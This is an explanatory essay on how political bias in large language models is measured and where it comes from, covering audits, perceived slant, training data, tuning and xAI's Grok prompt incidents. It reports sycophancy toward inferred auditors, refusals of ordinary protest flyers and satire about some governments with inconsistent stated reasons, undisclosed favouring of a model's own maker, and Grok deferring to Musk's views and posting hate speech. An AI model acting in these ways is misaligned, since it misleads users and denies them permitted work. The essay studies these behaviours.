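*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) applied this measure to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys. The six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

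Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each of the 500 most partisan questions reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent, depending on the model. Naming a progressive Democrat instead raised the original share only to 85–93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models are partly telling testers what they seem to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. When nobody stated an identity, the models usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking, and 75 per cent of the time they picked the Democratic answer as the one that person wanted. This suggests sycophancy, though the researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. They also found that the models that leaned furthest left shifted the most to the right. That correlation is weaker evidence,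 because it rests on six models and uses the same baseline to measure both the lean and the shift.

The size of the shift is much harder to dispute than its cause. A conservative who mentions their politics may get conservative answers from a model that scores on the left on every questionnaire, so one score can't describe how the model responds to all its users.

### What readers in both parties see

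For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and assess their slant. Across 180,126 assessments, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

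The Democrats' agreement is important because they would have had little reason to see the same slant if Republicans had only been expressing distrust of technology companies.

Readers might still mistake an unwelcome fact for a political opinion. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle, but they advise policymakers to treat perceived slant as one criterion among several. Readers are also better at judging the arguments they see than at noticing a missing one, especially one they have never heard.

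Part of the lean was easy to reduce. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent, readers found them more neutral, and Republicans were modestly more interested in using the models. Stray and colleagues measured approval instead of slant and found a similar pattern in newer models' default answers, except Grok's.

### Matched prompts

In 2023, Brookings checked a claim on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. The claim was true in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump too. This kind of comparison is easy to understand because the requests differ only in the name, but one pair of requests proves little, and the result can change within weeks.

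Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) automated the comparison on a much larger scale. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if it gave both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

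The comparison between companies is less reliable than it looks from those figures. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, and it tested Claude with a system prompt instructing it to be so. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, and it acknowledges that system prompts can change the results noticeably. Some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore come from the set-up, though Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

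Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the marking. To check it, Anthropic had GPT-5 mark a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognized 19.2 per cent of far-left content and only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Labelling news differs from comparing two essays against written criteria, so this finding doesn't discredit Anthropic's scores, but it is a good reason to have graders from both parties check them.

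Even a model with a perfect score could still favour one side when a user asks it a question. The test included some opinion questions, but many of its requests were for drafts, and a model can draft equally well for both sides without answering questions evenhandedly. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, because a model loses the same marks whichever side it helps less.

### The same request about different governments

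Researchers can also give models matching prompts about different countries. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about national leaders, offices and institutions, and repeated every request five times.

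On average, the models refused 14 per cent of these requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where the restrictive countries' speech laws don't apply.

The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the law against insulting him. When asked for flyers against Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, other models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but they produced flyers attacking Trump or King Charles.

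The Board also asked the models for opinions. Those that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so it would be too simple to say that the models lean towards authoritarian ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but usually because of the danger to protesters, which looks more like caution than sympathy for the governments. That caution still doesn't help a Thai student in Sydney who wants a flyer and is in no danger.

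The Board couldn't determine the cause, and the two groups of five countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws. It also tested the underlying models through developers' interfaces, so a finished chatbot may behave differently. But a test built around Democrats and Republicans would miss even a gap this large, and a model could do very well on it while making it harder to mock some governments than others.

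### Why OpenAI and the Washington Post got such different results

OpenAI said in October 2025 that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. In June 2026, the Washington Post reported that 80 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The two figures measure very different things, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

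For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
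- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

Scores measured the severity of bias from 0 to 1, where 1 was very biased, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a tenth of the answers were biased. The worst results for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

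OpenAI got the figure of 0.01 per cent by applying the same grading to a sample of everything people ask ChatGPT, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred is political, its estimate means that fewer than 1 per cent of political answers are biased, but if only one in a thousand is political, up to 10 per cent of them could be. The announcement doesn't say what share of responses are political, so readers can't work out how often political answers are biased, which is probably what most of them want to know.

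This can't be the whole explanation. If 80 per cent of political answers were biased by OpenAI's standard, politics would have to come up in fewer than one response in 8,000, which seems too rare. The Post must also have counted something else or tested under different conditions.

The Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's conservative principles.

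The Post had told the models to answer in at most 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed the unusual conditions one at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
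| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Most of the fall came from the instructions. It is hard to fit both sides of a debate into 30 words, and one of the Post's other instructions called the answer an "essay", which may have prompted the models to argue a case.

The fringe questions don't divide Americans in the way the scoring assumed. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, but the Post scored "no" as left-leaning. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That cut-off is reasonable, but it is still the author's choice.

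Different graders don't seem to account for much of the gap between the Post and the replication. The replication used AI models as graders, and one of them matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases. People and models can apparently agree on which arguments an answer contains. Rating an answer's bias on OpenAI's scale takes more interpretation, and OpenAI used its own model and criteria to do it. OpenAI and the Post also tested different versions of ChatGPT, eight months apart.

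So the Post's 80 per cent is a poor guide to normal conversations. But GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the replication. The Post's coding would count a model as balanced if it mentioned both sides, even if it always preferred the same one. When the author graded for preference, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, even without the system prompt and the fringe questions, compared with 29.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the lean was mild, and the author rated only 10.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers as solidly left.

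OpenAI's criteria should detect some of this, since they penalize one-sided coverage of questions with several legitimate answers. Its figure is reassuring about how often the average user will encounter political bias in ChatGPT, but not about how ChatGPT answers someone who asks whether to abolish the death penalty.

OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models move much further for a conservative user. These findings could both be true, though they seem inconsistent, because a model that starts on the left needs only a small push to end up far from the middle, while a conservative user has to move it back across the middle.

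### Direction, size and differences between models

On American issues, most leading models lean left. The lean appears in questionnaires, comparisons with surveys, ratings by Republicans and Democrats, and coding of arguments. The forced choices and tight word limits in some of these tests can't explain the whole result. Westwood and colleagues found the lean in answers to ordinary questions, and it persisted in the replication of the Post's test after the author removed the artificial instructions.

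Studies agree less about the size of the lean. GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers ranged from 16 to 80 per cent depending on the instructions and the choice of questions, and a stated identity was enough to move all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested right of centre. A percentage therefore means little without a description of the test that produced it. On ordinary questions about live controversies, the evidence suggests that models more often show a mild preference than refuse to mention the other side.

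OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Gemini the most balanced in both the Westwood study and the Post's test. Claude came between them in the Post's test. But Gemini also shows some lean. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that the biased answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude leaned left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

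Grok's lean is less clear. Its biased answers leaned mainly right in Forum AI's test, but the Post found more left-only answers from it than right-only ones. On trans rights, it gave only the right-leaning view, which is also Elon Musk's. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, so a company's advertising doesn't reliably indicate its model's politics. These rankings apply to models released before autumn 2026, and companies replace their models every few months.

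### Why a lean isn't an error, and zero isn't neutrality

A model can be politically balanced and still get facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections in Forum AI's test contained at least one factual error. Grok did worst, at nearly 52 per cent, although Stray and colleagues had found that the default answers of an earlier or similar version came closest to pleasing both sides equally. Forum AI also announced that 90 per cent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines three faults, so it doesn't measure political lean.

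A model can also lean toward one party because its answers are correct. Suppose a test has 20 factual questions on which the parties disagree, and the evidence supports the answer more common among Democrats on 12 of them and the one more common among Republicans on 8. A model that got everything right would agree with Democrats 60 per cent of the time, and it would have to get two answers wrong to reach 50 per cent.

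The parties also change their positions. Before Trump, many Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm. A model that repeats this evidence today may score as left-leaning, though neither its answer nor the evidence has changed.

Critics still have a fair complaint, because accuracy doesn't justify all of the lean. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty and for higher taxes on the wealthy. Both positions depend on values, so no study could prove them correct. A model that argues only one side of such a question treats the other side unfairly, even if it makes no factual error.

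A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is neutral. Leans in opposite directions on different issues can average out to zero, and a model that refused every political question would also show no preference. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who compare models with a quiz's midpoint or with the spread of public opinion don't argue that either baseline is neutral.

The wording of a question can also make zero the wrong target. The Post asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives would choose academic freedom too, but the Post scored it as the left's position. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's method counted this as balance, but a reader could equally call it poor judgment.

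The zero point on a scale of political lean also depends on the country. In most English-speaking countries other than the United States, many conservatives support public health care, which counts as a left-wing cause in American politics. A model that gave the same answer about health care everywhere could score zero in the United States and well to the right in Britain.

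## Where political lean comes from, and whether an untuned model is neutral

Finished chatbots lean left on American issues. Critics of safety tuning attribute this to the tuning, because they assume a model has no political values until its developer tunes it. But the lean could instead come from the training text, with tuning only making it visible. To find out which is true, researchers have to examine base models, which learn only to predict text, and then follow the lean through each later stage of training.

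### Early tests of base models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the replies of 60 groups of Americans. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base | AI21 tuned |
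|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The opinions OpenAI's base model expressed were about equally close to those of conservatives and liberals. Its tuned model was clearly closer to liberals, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, and best matched the opinions of educated and well-off people. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated an earlier model's answers were mostly young and had degrees, but outsiders don't know who rated answers for its commercial models. Tuning shifted the opinions of AI21's model much less, so human feedback doesn't always have the same political effect.

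A base model can score well with every group by giving each answer the same probability. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.9 with both groups, whereas one that always answers "yes" scores 0.6 and 0.4. The first model seems fair to both sides, but a coin toss would get the same scores.

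In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most of the chatbots scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre, which is probably the best evidence critics have that models start out neutral. But the base models' scores were hardly distinguishable from those that random answers would produce. About 42 per cent of their replies were unusable, and the program that sorted their replies into the permitted answers agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56 per cent of the time. Rozado called these results inconclusive. He also pointed out that a test-taker can score in the centre either by holding moderate views or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, and the base models seemed to do the latter.

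Rozado's later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again placed base models near the centre on questionnaires, but found a very mild left lean with three other methods. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example of why questionnaires work poorly on base models. The base version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its answers show a habit of answering "no" and can't be used to measure its politics.

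### One model, many voices

Even with a perfect questionnaire, a base model's political lean would be hard to measure, because the model continues whatever text it is given. It will probably answer a question about rent control one way after the opening lines of a tenants' newsletter and another way after those of a landlords' newsletter. Either answer can be a good prediction of what comes next without being the model's settled position.

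We can think of the model's chance of answering "yes" as an average of how often each voice in the training text would answer "yes", weighted by that voice's weight in the current context. Suppose the text contains only two voices on rent control, supporters who answer "yes" 90 per cent of the time and sceptics who do so 20 per cent of the time.

| Context | Weight of supporters | Weight of sceptics | Probability of "yes" |
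|---|---|---|---|
| No particular context | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| A landlords' newsletter | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| An assistant's reply, after tuning | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

In the last row, tuning has produced a strong lean without teaching the model anything new about rent control. Training a model to write like a patient, well-informed assistant may give more weight to writers who sound like that, and those writers may tend to share political views. Rozado also considered the possibility that the lean could come from the training text and emerge only after tuning, even if the tuning was politically neutral.

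Nobody can get a neutral position from a base model without first choosing what text to put before the question. Averaging over many contexts doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose those too. The mixture of voices also depends on how much each group wrote and how much of that writing the developer collected, so it isn't impartial.

### The text that models learn from

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training text of three open models and used AI models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

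| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, assistant training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
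| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, assistant training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, though most documents were neutral. In a test on news articles, the labelling models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which would understate the imbalance. But about one in six of the articles they labelled left-leaning were not. A separate check using the known leanings of news outlets also found a leftward imbalance in three of the base collections.

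The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated collections, were more politically lopsided than the two used to train OLMo's base model. The collections drew on different sources, so this doesn't prove that filtering reduces political lean, but it also doesn't support the idea that less curated text is more balanced.

Ceron and colleagues also tested the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, varying the wording and collecting 2,160 answers to each. OLMo's base model took a statistically significant position in six of eight policy areas, and its positions leaned the same way as the finished assistant's. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Pythia took significant positions in only four areas and slightly favoured restrictive migration policy.

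This is the most direct evidence against the premise that a model has no lean before tuning. It is less certain that the lean comes from the training text. Across the eight policy areas, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training text (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). But the four base collections correlated even more strongly with one another (0.96), so a model's positions would probably also match those in a collection it was never trained on. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train the same model again on text with a different political balance.

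### What assistant training adds

The critics are right that tuning can increase a model's political lean. The example conversations used to tune OLMo contained less political content than the text its base model was trained on, but that content was much more one-sided.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' positions throughout assistant training. They trained the same base models on either WildChat, a popular set of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a popular set of AI-generated tasks and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that share but raised support by 15 points.

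Neither set was meant to teach politics. About two-thirds of the relevant Alpaca examples supported whatever topic they discussed, so the model may have learned to be agreeable rather than left-wing. On an American scale, supporting immigration counts as left-leaning and supporting gun rights as right-leaning. A developer could therefore leave out safety tuning and still add a political lean by teaching the model to be helpful.

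Controlled experiments show how a small imbalance can grow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, selected 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained base models on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones, then calculated an agreement score:

**agreement with Democrats = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)**

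If 70 per cent of the examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model scores 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. All five sequences of training methods amplified the majority view on questions that the examples covered, whichever party's view it was. The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering. The models were fairly small and learned directly from opinion questions, so the experiment identifies a mechanism but can't show how much of ChatGPT's lean the mechanism explains.

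Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pass its preferences to another model that learns from its answers, even when the training examples include no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train models on other models' output, so this transfer may be one reason chatbots from rival companies lean the same way. Rozado had suggested this explanation but doubted that it could account for every model.

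Further tuning can undo a political lean, depending on the method. Training on more examples, split evenly between the parties, brought the models close to agreeing equally with both, wherever they started. A common form of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left them near their original positions when the pairs were balanced.

The political effect of ordinary preference training is less settled. Bhatia and colleagues found that it changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than political position. Some of their results showed larger changes, though, and one method raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that OLMo's safety-related values increased while it learned from examples and decreased during preference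 training. Those values aren't the same as a political lean, but the result is a reason not to assume that all tuning pushes a model in the same direction.

### Graders and written principles

Developers often automate preference training with a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models trained on the same judgments can still have different values. In one example, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a request to name the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the Llama-based model favored "freedom".

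Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base versions of Gemma and Llama. Love and freedom aren't opposing political positions, so this isn't evidence of a left or right lean. But it is evidence against the idea that base models have no values until they are trained on people's preferences. A grader built on a base model grades partly by that model's values.

Written principles are the most deliberate source of a model's values, and a principle against harm takes on a political lean when raters or developers decide which harms to count. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because those aims fit progressive ideas about fairness and avoiding harm. If so, critics would have a strong case that safety tuning is partisan by nature. But conservatives care about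 harm and fairness too, and often disagree with progressives about what counts as either. Someone who opposes abortion, for example, is trying to prevent what they see as a very serious harm.

Developers can also write principles against taking sides, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. Google's Gemini models come close to balance on several tests despite their safety tuning, which suggests that a strong lean is not inevitable.

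Critics can fairly ask companies to correct any lean that their tuning adds, but companies are also responsible for the lean of a model they leave untuned. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) warns on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the companies controlling these models can filter what people learn by choosing which biases to correct and which to ignore. A company that knows its training text leans one way and releases the model unchanged has chosen to ignore a bias.

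### Training for truth alone

A developer might hope to keep a model politically neutral by rewarding only true statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models built on three sizes of Pythia. They trained each size separately on four sets of true and false statements, covering encyclopedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

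Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on labour unions and also appeared on climate and energy, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. A general left-wing slant in the truth itself would not explain this difference between topics.

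The lean remained even when Fulay and colleagues removed political statements, a possible source of it, from the training sets before training. They had found few such statements, about 2 per cent in one set and less than 1 per cent in the others.

The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained the word "not" more often, a reward model might penalize the word rather than the falsehood. The researchers tested this by training a much simpler program that looked only at short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the AI-written set of obvious facts but not on the other three sets. Simple word patterns therefore probably don't explain most of the lean, though a language model can detect subtler differences in tone. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts.

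Factual errors may also be more common on one side of politics than the other. Fisher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the quality of information differs by political viewpoint. If false claims often appear near right-wing opinions in a base model's training data, training the model to reject the claims might lower its scores for the opinions too. This would fit the result on climate, where the parties dispute facts. It fits the result on unions less well, because facts alone can't settle whether workers should have more bargaining power.

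Finally, the models may have generalized from facts to values. Perhaps the people who wrote the most careful factual prose in the training text also tended to hold certain political views, so rewarding their accuracy also raised the scores of their opinions. A larger model would probably learn such associations better, which fits the increase in lean with model size. Two later findings make this explanation more plausible, though neither repeats the experiment. Ceron and colleagues found that the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, had the largest excess of left-leaning documents among the four pretraining datasets they examined. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models.

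This explanation seems the most likely of the four, but the experiment can't confirm it. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for some other goal would produce just as much lean, in which case truth would have little to do with it.

The result matters for Trump's order, which demands both truth and neutrality. Suppose a vendor trains a model only on well-established facts, and the model then favours unions. The order forbids vendors from "intentionally" encoding political judgments, and this vendor has not done so, but an agency that tests the model will still find a lean. The vendor can correct it by training the model to present both sides of disputes about values while leaving its factual answers alone. The two demands are therefore compatible, but meeting both takes more tuning, which a rule against developers adding values would forbid.

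### Different makers and countries

To compare 19 models without asking for their opinions, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to judge how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

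American models working in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models working in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest. The same model also gave different judgments depending on the language of the question, which suggests that the training text in each language has its own influence.

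Among American models, Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The companies' politics, at least as most people perceive them, don't easily explain this grouping. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, so their evidence does not fully support their paper's title. The models date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to the companies' current products.

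Models built in different countries can also share a political lean. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models on a version of the Political Compass Test scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were the furthest left, both at −1.23. Silicon Valley's politics would not easily explain so strong a lean in a model from a company in Hangzhou. Similar training text, or training on other models' answers, is a better explanation for the shared lean. Local choices and pressures can then add differences on particular subjects, such as the Chinese government.

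A model can also have a bias that isn't political, such as favouring its maker. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a factual estimate of how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its estimate. A test for left or right lean would not have detected this bias.

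### Grok's instructions

The system prompt is the last source of lean and the easiest to change. Elon Musk's company xAI showed this several times in 2025 and explained in posts on X what had gone wrong.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its values, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so outsiders could check them.

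In June, after Grok wrote that the right had been responsible for more political violence than the left since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on the problem. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks.

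xAI apologized four days later. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. Its engineers tested the instructions and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its values for the sake of engagement and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

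By this account, the instruction to copy users' tone may have done as much damage as the one about political correctness, and nobody meant to restore either. This doesn't show that every attempt to correct a left lean will end the same way. But the line about political correctness wasn't neutral, because it singled out one group whose objections Grok should disregard. Someone at xAI presumably wrote it to make Grok more candid, but it added another political value to the system.

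Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added another instruction telling Grok to rely on its independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

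## Weaker versions of the neutral-tool claim

A critic of safety tuning can accept that base models may have a political lean and that factual answers depend on somebody's standard of evidence, and still defend a weaker version of the neutral-tool claim. There are four main candidates:

- Declared aim: the system serves one stated aim, such as accuracy, and no outside value affects its answers.
- User control: users supply the values, and the developer discloses any defaults.
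- Minimal values: developers add as few non-epistemic values as they can and justify each one.
- Choice of systems: no single system is neutral, but users can choose among many.

Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a good question for testing these weaker versions. The question is factual, but both political sides care about the answer, and economists have studied it for nearly a hundred years.

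### The evidence on minimum wages

*Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) compared studies by the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent that a minimum wage adds to the affected workers' average pay. The median of 72 journal studies was −0.13, so an increase that raised average pay by 10 per cent would cut employment by 1.3 per cent.

One of the two economists summarized the review in *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports higher minimum wages. According to the summary, 90 per cent of the studies of broad groups of workers found no job losses or only small ones. "Small" covers anything between −0.4 and zero. The table shows what that range means for 1,000 workers whose average pay rises by 10 per cent.

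| Elasticity | Jobs lost | Change in the group's total pay | The institute's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 (median of studies since 2010) | 4 | +9.6% | Small |
| −0.13 (median of 72 journal studies) | 13 | +8.6% | Small |
| −0.40 | 40 | +5.6% | Small |
| −0.80 | 80 | +1.2% | Medium |

Total pay is the number of remaining jobs multiplied by the higher average pay. With an elasticity of −0.13, that is 0.987 × 1.10, or about 1.086 times the original total. People could reasonably disagree about whether 40 lost jobs is a small number, depending on whether they care more about the group's total income or about the people who lost their jobs.

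Economists also disagree about how minimum-wage increases affect employment. An influential 2019 study of 138 American increases found no overall job loss. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalysed essentially the same data and found significant losses, especially in restaurants. The earlier study had measured jobs as a share of the population. If a state went from 1,000,000 people and 600,000 jobs before an increase to 980,000 people and 588,000 jobs afterwards, that share would stay at 60 per cent despite the loss of 12,000 jobs. The result also depended on which wage levels the researchers included and whether they gave large states more weight.

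Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think it is a mistake to divide by a population that the minimum wage may change. Lise and Nath, in *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities*, found substantial job losses in restaurants, retail and health after a large minimum wage increase in Minneapolis. So a chatbot can't answer well with a plain yes or no when asked whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment.

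### Serving accuracy and nothing else

The declared-aim version treats neutrality as relative to an aim. If the aim is accuracy, a developer's politics, profits and wish to please users must not influence the system's claims about jobs. The critic can no longer treat the untuned model as the neutral starting point.

Accuracy is a substantial aim, and asking a model for it changes how the model affects people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

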